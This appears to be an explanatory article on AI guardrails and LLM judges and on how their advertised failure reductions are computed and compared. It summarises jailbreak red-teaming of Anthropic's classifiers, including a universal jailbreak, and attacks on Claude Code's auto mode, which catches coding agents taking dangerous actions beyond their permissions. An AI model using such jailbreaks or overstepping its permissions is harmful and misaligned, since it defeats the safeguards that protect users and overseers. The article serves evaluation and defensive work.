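# Whether reported failure reductions for AI guardrails can be compared across benchmarks and tasks

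## Guardrails, LLM judges and how their errors are counted

An AI guardrail is an automatic check that runs while an AI system is in use and can block or change an input, an output or an action. Businesses put guardrails around products built on large language models (LLMs, the kind of model behind ChatGPT and Claude) because the model alone does not reliably follow the business's rules. Some of those rules are general, such as giving nobody help with a violent crime, but many are specific to one business. For example, Air Canada was held legally responsible for refunds that its chatbot had mistakenly offered to customers. *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) cites the case as a harm far outside any standard list of dangerous topics.

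Guardrail makers compete on how few mistakes their products make. Plurai's April 2026 launch page on Product Hunt, a typical example, advertises "over 43% fewer failures" than an LLM judge, which is a general language model (here GPT-5) prompted to decide whether a text or action meets a stated criterion. Interpreting such a figure requires knowing what the guardrail was checking, what it was compared with, and which mistakes were counted.

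### Checking during use and scoring afterwards

OpenAI's developer documentation page *Guardrails and human review* sorts guardrails by where they run. Input guardrails check the user's request before the main model starts work. Output guardrails check the final answer and can redact parts of it, and tool guardrails check what goes into and comes out of the other software that the model calls. In the page's example, a customer-support agent has an input guardrail that uses a second model to check whether the user wants help with maths homework. If so, the program stops and the main model never receives the request.

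An evaluator scores a response after the system has produced it but, unlike a guardrail, does not affect whether the user gets it. According to hamel.dev's *What’s the difference between guardrails & evaluators?*, teams use the scores for dashboards, regression tests and model improvement. Teams also run evaluations before release, which makes problems visible before they affect users, according to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. Guardrails are meant to catch the problems that still occur in live use.

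Mistakes have different consequences for evaluators and guardrails. A wrong score from an evaluator puts a bad entry on a dashboard, whereas a false alarm from a guardrail denies a customer something harmless. According to hamel.dev, teams treat such false alarms as product bugs.

The same entry describes guardrails as simple, fast tools (keyword lists, format checks, light classifiers) that must run within a few milliseconds, and evaluators as the place where most LLM judging happens. Many current products don't match this description. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has an "auto mode" in which a full language model decides whether each risky command may run. Plurai sells its small trained models for "evals and guardrails". So a guardrail differs from an evaluator in when it runs and whether it can stop anything, but both may use the same model.

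### Four kinds of guardrail

Llama Guard, WildGuard and ShieldGemma are fixed-category safety classifiers, trained to sort prompts and answers by a set list of harms, such as violence or self-harm. They are quick and do well on the listed harms. A company that wants to forbid something else usually has to retrain the model or use a different one.

Policy-reading guardrails, such as DynaGuard, take the rules as part of their input, so the company can change the guardrail's behaviour by editing a document. OpenAI trained a pair of models called gpt-oss-safeguard to label content in the same way, under whatever policy the user supplies. But following a long policy is hard even for the best general models. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can name every rule that a conversation breaks, using 1,000 conversations and policies that average about twenty rules. At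 the easiest level, each rule stands alone. The middle level adds exceptions and conditions. In one conversation about privacy, a user's looming deadline waives the ordinary rule, but the exception requires the chatbot to tell the user to stop compiling data until lawyers have cleared it, and the chatbot fails to do so. The hardest level rewrites the policy in invented concepts, so that a model cannot rely on what it already knows about safety. GPT-5.5, the best of the 15 models tested, named exactly the right set of rules in 54.0% of cases at the easiest level, 35.3% at the middle level and 12.9% at the hardest. This scoring is strict, since one wrong rule makes the whole case a failure, even if the model is right that the conversation is unsafe.

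A developer can also train a small model for a single policy. Mazza and Levi did this for four tasks in *BARRED* (2026). One of their policies requires a customer-service agent to send a set message once a user has repeated the same thing three times; another forbids the agent to disclose where individual employees are. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) on gpt-oss-safeguard offers some independent support for the approach, conceding that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still beat a model that reasons directly from the policy. Such examples are hard to get, so Mazza and Levi, who both work at Plurai, have a language model write 1,000 for each task.

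The remaining option is to use an LLM judge as the guardrail without training it, and to put the policy in its prompt. Mazza and Levi object that prompted models are expensive to run and inconsistent on borderline cases. They are promoting an alternative, but the complaint is common. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how auto mode reduces the cost by working in two stages. First, a fast filter, told to err on the side of blocking, gives a yes-or-no answer. The model then reviews only the flagged actions a second time, reasoning at length before it decides.

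These kinds overlap. DynaGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard both began as general language models and were then trained further. An advertisement that compares "a guardrail" with "an LLM judge" is therefore often comparing two language models that differ in size, training and prompt.

### Three jobs for an LLM judge

Studies of guardrails use LLM judges in three roles, and readers can easily lose track of which one a sentence refers to.

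One use of an LLM judge is as a baseline for a guardrail. The guardrail's maker runs the judge on the same cases and reports how much better the guardrail did. The reference judge is the particular judge used in such a comparison, with its prompt and settings. Mazza and Levi used several, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini. They gave each one the task's policy in a prompt and had it classify the test cases.

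A grader determines which answers count as failures. When OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard as an ordinary chatbot, a use OpenAI advises against, language models graded the replies as unsafe or not. The reported failure rates are counts of those grades, so they include the graders' mistakes.

An LLM judge can also label the data used to train a guardrail. For DynaGuard's training data, Hoover and colleagues had GPT-4o check each dialogue against one rule at a time and mark the violations. They wrote the test cases separately, with much more human work.

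*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) lists three uses of LLM judges, taken from an earlier survey: evaluating performance, improving models, and constructing data. A judge used as a grader falls under the first, and one used as a source of labels falls under the last. Using a judge as a rival to a guardrail is not on the list, which is perhaps why guardrail papers seldom distinguish this use from the others. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) includes a checklist on which authors report whether their LLM scored the output of other models or annotated text that no model had written. A similar checklist item would help in guardrail papers.

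One model can fill two of these roles in a single study. In *BARRED*, GPT-5-mini wrote the training examples. Two more copies of it then debated each example with an "advocate" for the proposed label, and the example went into the training set only if both came to agree with the label. GPT-5-mini was also one of the models that the trained guardrail was compared against. The guardrail could still meaningfully outperform it, because a label that survives a debate may well be better than one from a single prompt. When Mazza and Levi left out the vetting, accuracy on human-annotated cases fell from 85% to 58%. Human annotators also supplied or checked the test answers, so the guardrail was not scored against unchecked GPT-5-mini labels.

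### Counting errors on 200 cases

No guardrail can enforce every possible policy without error. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that a guardrail can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if an algorithm can decide whether an output breaks the policy, and for some policies no such algorithm exists. The theorem doesn't show how often guardrails make errors, so measuring that requires running the guardrail on cases with known answers and counting its errors.

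Suppose a reference judge and a guardrail each give a verdict on the same 200 test cases, of which 100 are real violations and 100 are acceptable. The counts below are invented, and the figures under them are calculated from those counts.

| | Reference judge | Guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| Violations flagged | 80 | 90 |
| Violations missed | 20 | 10 |
| Acceptable cases flagged | 10 | 8 |
| Acceptable cases passed | 90 | 92 |
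| **Miss rate** | 20% | 10% |
| **False alarm rate** | 10% | 8% |
| **Error rate** | 15% | 9% |
| **Precision** | 88.9% | 91.8% |
| **Recall** | 80% | 90% |
| **F1** | 84.2% | 90.9% |

In the reference judge's column, the miss rate is the share of real violations that get through, 20 out of 100. Papers usually call it the false negative rate. Recall is one minus the miss rate, or 80%. The false alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of acceptable cases that the judge flags, 10 out of 100. The error rate counts both kinds of mistake as a share of all cases, 30 out of 200, or 15%.

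Precision starts from the flags instead. The judge flagged 90 cases and 80 of them were real violations, which makes 88.9%. F1, the score that most guardrail papers report, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.889 × 0.80 / (0.889 + 0.80) = 0.842

F1 is a harmonic mean, so it is closer to the lower of precision and recall, and high recall alone cannot give a guardrail a high F1. A guardrail that flagged all 200 cases would have perfect recall and a miss rate of zero, but its precision would be 50% and its F1 only 66.7%. Its false alarm rate would be 100%, which would make it unusable. Acceptable cases that a guardrail correctly passes are not part of the F1 calculation.

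Guardrails trained on fixed categories can do much worse on this score when tested on company-specific rules. WildGuard averaged 80.0% on six safety benchmarks but got 20.9% on Hoover and colleagues' own test of such rules. Llama Guard 3 fell from 72.1% to 13.1%, even though they had put the company's rules into its prompt as a custom category.

Many guardrails produce a score and flag anything above a threshold, so lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. Jev, the model tested in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), returns a probability, for example, and the developer's own code sets the value at which to block.

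Claude Code's auto mode shows the same tradeoff without an explicit threshold. The fast filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding a second, slower check cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Anthropic measured the false alarm rate on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees and the miss rate on just 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped, so 17% is about nine missed actions. Combining the two rates into an overall error rate also requires the violation share, the fraction of all cases that are real violations.

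### From error rates to "fewer failures"

The absolute reduction in failures is the reference's failure rate minus the new rate, in percentage points. The relative reduction is that difference divided by the reference rate. In the table, the error rate falls from 15% to 9%, an absolute reduction of 6 points and a relative reduction of 6/15, or 40%. If "failure" means only a missed violation, the same 200 cases give reductions of 10 points and 50%, so an advertiser could honestly claim either 40% or 50%.

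Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked auto mode with synthetic examples of harmful behaviour, and Anthropic then strengthened the guardrail. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the guardrail's miss rate on the attacks fell from 12% to 7%, which is a drop of 5 percentage points, or 42% fewer misses. Anthropic adds that the attacks were malicious by design and warns against treating 7% as the miss rate on real traffic.

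A reduction can also be measured against people instead of an earlier version or another model. Anthropic slipped one dangerous command into a coding session for each of 1,053 paid testers. The testers stopped 143 of these commands, and auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands. The testers therefore missed 910 and auto mode missed 116, a relative reduction of 87%.

If one product has a reported failure reduction of 43% and another has one of 60%, the percentages alone don't show whether the second product is better, or whether either reduction would hold on a task its maker never tried. Each percentage is one minus the ratio of the product's failure rate to its reference's failure rate, so readers can't recover either rate from the percentage alone.

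Hoover and colleagues report a "relative error rate reduction" of 59.5% for one version of DynaGuard. They averaged F1 over two test sets and treated the shortfall from 100 as the error rate. The average rose from 33.9 to 73.2, so the shortfall fell from 66.1 to 26.8, and 1 − 26.8/66.1 is 59.5%. Their baseline was Qwen3-4B, the small open model they started from, before any of their guardrail training. Plurai's 43% figure uses GPT-5 as the baseline.

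## What counts as a failure

In the 200-case example, a failure was a wrong verdict. Many published percentages measure something else, because the guardrail's verdict is only one step between a user's request and the reply on the screen. If a guardrail misses a forbidden request but the underlying model refuses it, the guardrail has made an error and no harm has followed. Harmful text can also reach the user after a correct verdict. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a software bug that let users receive up to 128 more tokens (word fragments) after a guardrail had flagged the output as harmful.

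A tester might count wrong verdicts, only missed violations, successful attacks, policy breaches by the whole application, or harmful text that reaches a user. These counts can differ greatly even for the same system.

### Jailbreaks that succeed

Constitutional Classifiers are guardrails that Anthropic trained to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One classifier checks the user's input, and another checks the output as Claude writes it and can cut it off midway. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a test on 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model answer questions it would normally refuse. The jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers added, an absolute reduction of 81.6 percentage points and a relative reduction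 of 95%.

An attack counted as a success if a language model judged that the complete system's answer covered at least a quarter of the topics that a version of Claude without safety training covered. Sharma and colleagues also kept only prompts that got a harmful answer from such a version, which is probably one reason why the 86% is so high.

Without classifiers, Claude failed much less often on prompts written by people. Anthropic had paid outsiders to attack an earlier prototype of the classifiers, and Sharma and colleagues re-ran a random tenth of their prompts. Claude gave a harmful answer to about 14% of them without classifiers and 0.5% with the prototype. That is a relative reduction of 96%, almost the same as on the synthetic prompts, but an absolute reduction of only 13.5 points. The prototype also refused about 44% of normal traffic, which was too much for it to be deployed. The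 later version, which produced the 4.4% figure, added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate in a sample of 5,000 real conversations. That is about 19 conversations, too few for the increase to be statistically significant.

The grader in the synthetic test saw complete answers, but in live use, the user sees whatever Claude wrote before the classifier stopped it. Sharma and colleagues therefore cut each blocked output at the point where the classifier would have intervened, and found that 117 of the shortened outputs, from 1.17% of the attempts, were still harmful. The headline definition counts these attacks as blocked, though they would count as failures if a failure meant harmful text reaching a user.

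Anthropic worries most about universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that work on nearly every question in a field. A novice building a weapon would need many answers. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of Claude with guardrails for a week. Of the 339 people who got past at least one of the eight questions, four got past all eight, and one of those four had a universal jailbreak. Anyone who learned that jailbreak could have reused it, a risk that the tiny failure rate of one in more than 300,000 chats doesn't reflect.

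Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, used a measure closer to this concern when they tested the next generation. They counted "high-risk vulnerabilities", meaning attacks that got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model, and divided by the number of queries the attackers sent. Attackers found 13 in 695,000 queries against a re-creation of the older design, and one in 198,000 against the new system. The rate fell from 0.019 to 0.005 per thousand queries, a 73% drop. This is weak evidence of an improvement, because at the old rate attackers would be expected to find only 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, and would find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The guarded model, the questions and the rewards also changed between the two tests.

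Mixing the two measures produces misleading comparisons. A table by NeuralTrust (2026), a security vendor, has a row labelled "Jailbreak success rate" that lists 86% for the unguarded model, 4.4% for the first classifiers and 0.005 per 1,000 queries for the new ones. A reader who compared these figures directly would conclude that the new classifiers are almost 9,000 times better than the old. On the one measure that Cunningham and colleagues applied to both sets of classifiers, the new ones are less than four times better.

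### Harmless requests that a guardrail blocks

Makers also advertise reductions in false alarms. Anthropic announced that its new classifiers had cut refusals of harmless queries by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But the 0.38% was the increase in refusals over those Claude already made, whereas the 0.05% was the share of all queries that the new classifiers flagged during a month-long trial on live traffic. Some of the flagged queries may have deserved a refusal. Cunningham and colleagues also report that their re-creation of the older design, with its thresholds reset, refused 0.073% of queries in production. The drop from that figure to 0.05% is 32%.

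A more recent announcement, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), reports about 85% fewer "fallbacks", in which a classifier diverts a biology question to a less capable model. Anthropic had deliberately launched Fable 5 with nearly all biology blocked, then rewrote the classifier's rules to allow more benign questions and retrained the classifier. According to Anthropic, the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests and research that could be misused, but the announcement gives no miss rate. A student asking about lab results is now less likely to be diverted, but the 85% figure doesn't show whether dangerous requests get through more often.

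### Policy breaches in a whole application

NVIDIA makes NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for adding checks to a chatbot. NVIDIA's *Measuring the Effectiveness and Performance of AI Guardrails in Generative AI Applications* describes a test on a chatbot that answers questions about a company. NVIDIA put together 215 conversations and specified the desired behaviour for each, such as a refusal. An LLM judge compared the chatbot's replies with the desired ones, and people checked the harder cases. The chatbot scored 75.01% without guardrails, 83.0% with content moderation, 89.1% with jailbreak detection added, and 98.9% with a topic check as well.

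NVIDIA labels these scores "policy violations detected", which makes little sense for the 75%, because that version of the chatbot had no guardrail to detect anything. NVIDIA's *Evaluation Methodology* defines a "compliance rate" instead, the percentage of interactions that comply with a policy. The 75% is then simply how often the chatbot behaved well by itself. (It also doesn't correspond to a whole number of conversations out of 215, so it may be an average over several policies or several runs of the judge.)

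NVIDIA calls the rise from 75% to 99% an "improvement of 33%", since 99 is about a third more than 75. The same result cuts the failure rate from 25% to 1.1%, which is 96% fewer failures. A buyer who compared NVIDIA's 33% rise in successes with Plurai's 43% fall in failures would wrongly conclude that NVIDIA had achieved less. On a product page, NVIDIA also advertises "~50% better protection" for a setup with up to five guardrails.

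The table converts four of these results to relative reductions. Anthropic did not publish the fallback rates behind the 85%.

| Source | Event counted | Test data | Compared with | Change | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Jailbreak prompts that get a harmful answer | 10,000 synthetic prompts | Claude without classifiers | 86% to 4.4% | 95% |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Attacks that answer most of eight questions, per 1,000 queries | Queries from paid attackers | Re-creation of the older classifiers | 0.019 to 0.005 | 73% |
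| NVIDIA | Replies that break the chatbot's policies | 215 in-house conversations | Same chatbot without guardrails | 25% to 1.1% | 96% |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Biology questions diverted to a weaker model | Anthropic's own product tests | The classifier at launch | Not published | About 85% |

Anthropic's 95% and NVIDIA's 96% come from different kinds of tests. Anthropic used attacks chosen because they work on an unprotected model, while NVIDIA tested a company chatbot on rules that it already mostly followed. Neither figure predicts how that company's guardrail would do on the other's test.

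### How the violation share can reverse a result

Two makers who both count wrong verdicts can still get incompatible figures, because the weight of each kind of error depends on how common violations are:

error rate = violation share × miss rate + (1 − violation share) × false alarm rate

In this invented example, a guardrail misses 10% of violations and raises false alarms on 2% of non-violations, while an LLM judge misses 20% and raises false alarms on 1%. The table applies these rates to 100,000 cases, first when half are violations and then when 0.5% are.

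| | Guardrail, 50% violations | Judge, 50% violations | Guardrail, 0.5% violations | Judge, 0.5% violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed violations | 5,000 | 10,000 | 50 | 100 |
| False alarms | 1,000 | 500 | 1,990 | 995 |
| **Error rate** | 6% | 10.5% | 2.04% | 1.095% |
| **Precision** | 97.8% | 98.8% | 18.4% | 28.7% |
| **F1** | 93.8% | 88.4% | 30.6% | 42.2% |

When half the cases are violations, the guardrail makes 43% fewer errors than the judge. When only 0.5% are violations, the same guardrail makes 86% more errors than the same judge, because nearly all the errors are then false alarms and the guardrail raises twice as many of them.

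The error rates are equal when the guardrail adds as many false alarms as it prevents misses. If *v* is the violation share, this happens when 0.01 × (1 − *v*) = 0.10 × *v*, which gives *v* = 1/11, or about 9%. Below that share, the guardrail increases total errors, so its maker could truthfully advertise "43% fewer errors" to a customer who would get more of them.

Test sets often have a far higher share of violations than a typical product is likely to see. Fiddler's *Enterprise Guardrails Benchmarks Analysis* (2025), which compares the vendor's own guardrails with Amazon's and Microsoft's, uses "class-balanced" data, half violations and half acceptable cases. In *GATE AI* (2026), Goehausen and Sousa test their own attack detector on a combination of 16 public datasets, whose individual violation shares range from 0% to 100%.

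The same formula applies to Claude Code's auto mode, where the slower second check cut false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4% but raised misses from 6.6% to 17%. At those rates, the second check reduces total errors unless more than about 44% of the agent's actions are dangerous, which would be very unusual at work.

Minimising total errors may be the wrong goal. At a violation share of 0.5%, the invented guardrail stops 50 violations that the judge would miss, but raises 995 more false alarms than the judge. It is the better choice if one miss does more harm than about 20 false alarms. A miss seems likely to do that much harm when the subject is nerve agents, but less likely when a shop's chatbot sometimes goes off topic.

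### Thresholds and fixed false alarm rates

Precision and F1 also depend on the violation share. In the table, the guardrail's precision falls from 97.8% to 18.4% because false alarms come to outnumber the few real violations it flags. Its F1 also falls, dropping below the judge's. F1 scores from two test sets with different violation shares are therefore not comparable, even if the violations are equally hard to spot.

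Moving the threshold can have a similar effect. Goehausen and Sousa report results for their detector at two thresholds, on 12,111 samples. At the strict threshold, it catches 95.4% of attacks with a false alarm rate of 1.0%. At the looser one, it catches 98.9% with a false alarm rate of 4.2%. The miss rate falls from 4.6% to 1.1%, which could be reported as 76% fewer missed attacks even though the detector is the same.

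F1 is higher at the looser threshold (98.7%) than at the strict one (97.4%). About 73% of the samples are attacks, so extra false alarms barely lower F1, and a detector that flagged everything would score 84.4%. If attacks made up 0.5% of traffic and the detection and false-alarm rates at each threshold stayed the same, F1 would be about 48% at the strict threshold and 19% at the looser one, so a developer who chose the threshold by F1 on the test data would have chosen the wrong one for that traffic.

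Fiddler reports "best F1", which normally means the highest F1 at any threshold on the test data. Its own model produces a continuous score, which allows many thresholds, while the Amazon and Microsoft products return only low, medium or high. Fiddler leads Amazon on jailbreaks by 0.94 to 0.92, and some of that gap may come from having more thresholds to choose from.

A fairer method is to set each guardrail's threshold to give the same false alarm rate, and then compare their misses. The share of violations in the dataset then doesn't affect the comparison, because the miss rate involves only violations and the false alarm rate only acceptable cases. A guardrail also can't gain by flagging more. Goehausen and Sousa do something close to this by moving their threshold to match a competitor's published false alarm rate. On one dataset, ILION-bench, their detector's F1 is 74.6% at its usual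 strict threshold, against 85.2% for a rival. At the rival's false alarm rate of 7.9%, it scores 83.6%, so most of the apparent gap came from the difference in thresholds. They concede that choosing a threshold on the same data used for scoring slightly inflates their detector's result. A bigger obstacle is that their competitors publish the false alarm rate less often than any other figure, and on three datasets Goehausen and Sousa had to assume one.

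Even when testers fix the false alarm rate, it holds only for the data they used to set it. Cunningham and colleagues adjusted two of their systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. On Anthropic's production traffic, one then refused 0.073% and the other 0.038%. Difficult material can produce much larger differences. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, and 26% of those in GPQA, which has graduate-level questions.

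### Overlap with the model's own refusals

Even a miss rate measured on the right kind of data doesn't determine how much safer an application becomes, because the guardrail helps only with violations that the underlying model would otherwise have let through.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that users send 1,000 forbidden requests, and that the model alone refuses 800 and answers 200. The developer adds a guardrail that catches 900 of the 1,000. If it catches the same share of both groups, it stops 180 of the 200 requests that the model would have answered, and failures fall by 90%. But the requests that the model wrongly answers may also be the ones that the guardrail tends to miss. If all 100 of its misses are among the 200, then 100 harmful answers still reach users, and failures fall by only 50%. If a better model refused 900 of the requests, a guardrail that caught only those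 900 would prevent no failures.

The reduction in end-to-end failures is therefore the guardrail's recall on the cases that the model gets wrong, which can be higher or lower than its recall on all violations. It can be much lower if the model rarely fails on its own. If the model alone fails on 86% of violations, a guardrail that catches 90% of all violations must cut failures by at least 88%, because its misses can account for at most 10 of the 86 percentage points. If the model alone fails on 14%, the same guardrail might cut failures by as little as 29%.

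Anthropic's 95% and NVIDIA's 96% already account for this overlap because both companies ran the complete system with and without guardrails. Scores for a guardrail tested alone, such as DynaGuard's F1, don't account for it.

Two guardrails can overlap in the same way. Cunningham and colleagues paired a small external classifier with either a second external classifier or a probe, a classifier that reads the guarded model's internal activations and uses very little compute. The pair with the probe stopped more attacks. Its two classifiers overlapped less in which attempts they flagged as dangerous, so each was more likely to catch what the other missed.

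False alarms overlap with the model's refusals too. On 1,000 ordinary chemistry conversations, Sharma and colleagues found that Claude itself refused 3.6% and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. Without the classifiers, Claude would have answered only the second group. A false alarm rate measured on the classifiers alone would also include any conversations that Claude would have refused anyway.

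## How a relative reduction depends on what it is measured against

The same relative reduction can correspond to very different absolute reductions. One guardrail might cut failures from 40% to 20%, and another from 0.4% to 0.2%. Both can be reported as a 50% reduction, but over 10,000 cases the first prevents 2,000 failures and the second prevents 20. Medicine has the same problem with the risk ratio, which is the rate of an event in one group divided by its rate in another. *What's the Risk*, an introduction to such ratios, points out that risks of 0.2% and 0.1% give a ratio of 2, and so do risks of 90% and 45%. Another tutorial, *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, tells readers to be wary of studies that publish only relative measures, since these can make a modest benefit look large.

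Counting successes instead of failures, as NVIDIA did, also changes the percentage. If accuracy rises from 90% to 95%, failures fall by half but successes rise by only 5.6% (5/90). Counting successes shows a larger improvement when a product mostly fails. If accuracy rises from 10% to 20%, for example, successes double but failures fall by only 11% (10/90).

### The case for relative measures

A customer's reference judge will rarely fail at the same rate as the one in the advertisement, so it matters whether the relative or the absolute reduction is more likely to hold at a different starting rate. The absolute reduction can't hold if the starting rate is too low. A guardrail that cuts failures from 20% to 10% can't lower a 2% failure rate by 10 percentage points, but it could still halve it.

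Medical researchers have studied this question on a large scale because they often pool trials of the same treatment in which untreated patients faced different risks. *Issues in the selection of a summary statistic in meta-analysis* (Deeks, 2002) found that, across 551 systematic reviews, relative measures varied less on average from trial to trial than absolute differences did. In a second sample of 114 pooled analyses, treatments meant to prevent a bad event brought the largest absolute benefits where that event was most common. A constant percentage reduction in harm would produce this pattern, whereas a constant percentage rise in good outcomes would produce the largest benefits where the event was least common.

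Guardrails are also meant to prevent something bad, so a maker could reasonably argue from this evidence that "43% fewer failures" is a better guide for new customers than "6 points fewer". But Deeks found only an average tendency. He recommends that researchers also consider how they expect the particular treatment to work, and accepts that the right measure will sometimes remain uncertain.

### Risk ratios and odds ratios

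The two common relative measures are the risk ratio and the odds ratio, and medical statisticians disagree about which transfers better between settings. The risk ratio for failures is one minus the relative reduction, so a fall from 20% to 10% gives 0.5. The odds are failures divided by successes, so the same fall takes them from 20/80, or 0.25, to 10/90, or 0.11. The odds ratio is 0.11/0.25, or 0.44.

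When both rates are below about 10%, the two ratios are almost equal, as *Pitfalls of using the risk ratio in meta‐analysis* explains. At higher rates, they lead to very different predictions. The table shows the predicted failure rate of the guardrail that cut failures from 20% to 10% against other references, if each measure in turn stays constant.

| Reference's failure rate | If the absolute reduction stays at 10 points | If the relative reduction stays at 50% | If the odds ratio stays at 0.44 |
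|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Impossible | 1% | 0.9% |
| 20% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 40% | 25% | 31% |
| 80% | 70% | 40% | 64% |

In the last row, a constant odds ratio implies only 20% fewer failures, although the same guardrail had 50% fewer in the original test.

Doi, Furuya-Kanamori and colleagues (2020) argue in *Questionable utility of the relative risk in clinical research* that medicine should replace the risk ratio with the odds ratio as its main measure. In their hypothetical example, 77% of people with lung cancer smoked at least ten cigarettes a day, against 58% of people without it. When they hold those shares fixed and raise the proportion of the population with cancer from 10% to 90%, the odds ratio stays at 2.42 but the risk ratio falls from 2.24 to 1.11. Part of that fall is unavoidable because no risk can exceed 100%. When 90% of the population has cancer, the risk among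 people who smoke less is 83%, so the heavier smokers' risk can be at most 1.2 times as high.

Critics replied that odds ratios do vary with baseline risk in real trials. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Is the Odds Ratio “portable” in meta-analysis?*, examined 40,243 meta-analyses (pooled analyses of trials) and found that in most of them, odds ratios tended to be higher in trials with lower baseline risks. Xiao, Chu and colleagues, in *Odds Ratios are far from "portable"* (2021), added that the original argument is circular because it assumes the constant odds ratio it sets out to show. The smoking example has this problem, since fixing the shares at 77% and 58% also fixes the odds ratio. Xiao, Chu and colleagues concluded that neither ratio is portable everywhere, and recommended reporting how an effect varies with baseline risk. Doi's side repeated its position in *The Odds Ratio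 is "portable" across baseline risk* (2022), but agreed that researchers should convert the final result back into risks to make it interpretable.

The empirical evidence favors the critics. Deeks, too, had found no average difference in consistency between odds ratios and risk ratios. The odds ratio does have a mathematical advantage, which *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) restates. It can stay constant across very different baseline risks, while a constant risk ratio may imply a risk above 100%. This advantage matters less for guardrails, because halving a failure rate always gives a possible failure rate. The 100% limit does affect claims about successes. For example, no product can have 33% more successes than a judge that is already right 90% of the time.

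### Which medical assumptions hold for benchmarks

In a drug trial, the baseline risk is the patients' risk without the drug, and the drug acts on that risk. Similarly, a guardrail added to a chatbot removes some of the failures the chatbot would otherwise have had. But a guardrail evaluated as an alternative to an LLM judge replaces the judge and doesn't correct its errors.

So it matters why the judge's failure rate is high. If the cases are hard, the guardrail will probably fail more often too, and the ratio between the two failure rates might stay roughly the same. If the judge has a poor prompt, the guardrail's failure rate doesn't change. A guardrail that fails on 6% of cases has 50% fewer failures than a judge that fails on 12%. It has 75% fewer if a worse prompt makes the same judge fail on 24%, and 14% fewer if a better prompt lowers the judge's rate to 7%. The odds ratio changes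 too. The medical debate doesn't help here, because the comparator itself varies.

Guardrail research also seems to lack anything like the collections of trials that Deeks and later authors used. To learn which measure varies least, someone would have to test the same guardrail with the same judge on many datasets.

Benchmarks have one advantage over drug trials, where a patient usually gets either the drug or the placebo. A guardrail and a judge can both evaluate every case, so a difference in their scores on the same test set can't come from one of them having had easier cases.

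### Comparing two guardrails through a common judge

Suppose guardrail A cuts failures from 20% to 10% compared with one LLM judge, and guardrail B cuts them from 8% to 5.6% compared with another. A's maker can advertise 50% fewer failures, and B's maker only 30%. But if both were tested on the same cases, A fails on 100 per 1,000 and B on 56. B's percentage reduction is smaller only because its maker chose a stronger judge for the comparison, so makers have a reason to choose weak ones.

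If both makers had used the same judge, with the same settings and cases, the percentages alone would be enough to compare their products, because the judge's own failure rate would cancel out. A would have 50% as many failures as the judge, and B would have 70% as many. Dividing 0.5 by 0.7 gives about 0.71, so A would have about 29% fewer failures than B.

The baseline's failure rate cancels only if it is the same in both tests. Suppose both makers name the same model as their baseline judge, but A's maker gave it a careless prompt, so it failed on 20% of cases in A's test and 8% in B's. If A cut failures by 50%, to 10%, and B cut them by 30%, to 5.6%, the calculation would still give A 29% fewer failures than B, although A has 79% more (10/5.6).

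Chaining also works across a series of versions, by multiplying the shares of failures that remain. If a new guardrail has 50% fewer failures than the old one, and the old one had 40% fewer than the judge, then the new one has 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 times as many failures as the judge. This is a 70% reduction, not the 90% obtained by adding the two figures. The calculation requires scores for all three systems on the same cases, with the same definition of failure.

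When the cases differ, chaining gives only a prediction, because it assumes that each ratio would have been the same on the other maker's cases. The medical statisticians are arguing about whether ratios carry over in this way. Medical researchers nevertheless often chain results, for example to compare two drugs that have each been tested against placebo but never against each other. *Hidden in Plain Sight* says the standard method assumes that every study gives an unbiased estimate of the same underlying effect, and that researchers typically don't acknowledge this assumption. A benchmark can help by giving everyone the same reference, as AILuminate does when it grades AI systems relative to reference systems.

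### How much a judge's verdicts vary

"The same judge" is a demanding condition, because a judge's verdicts depend on much more than the name of the model.

Different models often disagree when judging the same cases. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) had several small commercial models judge the same records of AI agents at work under the same safety policy. GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed most often, on 88% of cases, and GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash agreed least often, on 63%. When two judges disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong, so at least one judge in the second pair has an error rate of 18.5% or more (half of the 37% of cases on which they disagreed). The agreement figures don't show which one.

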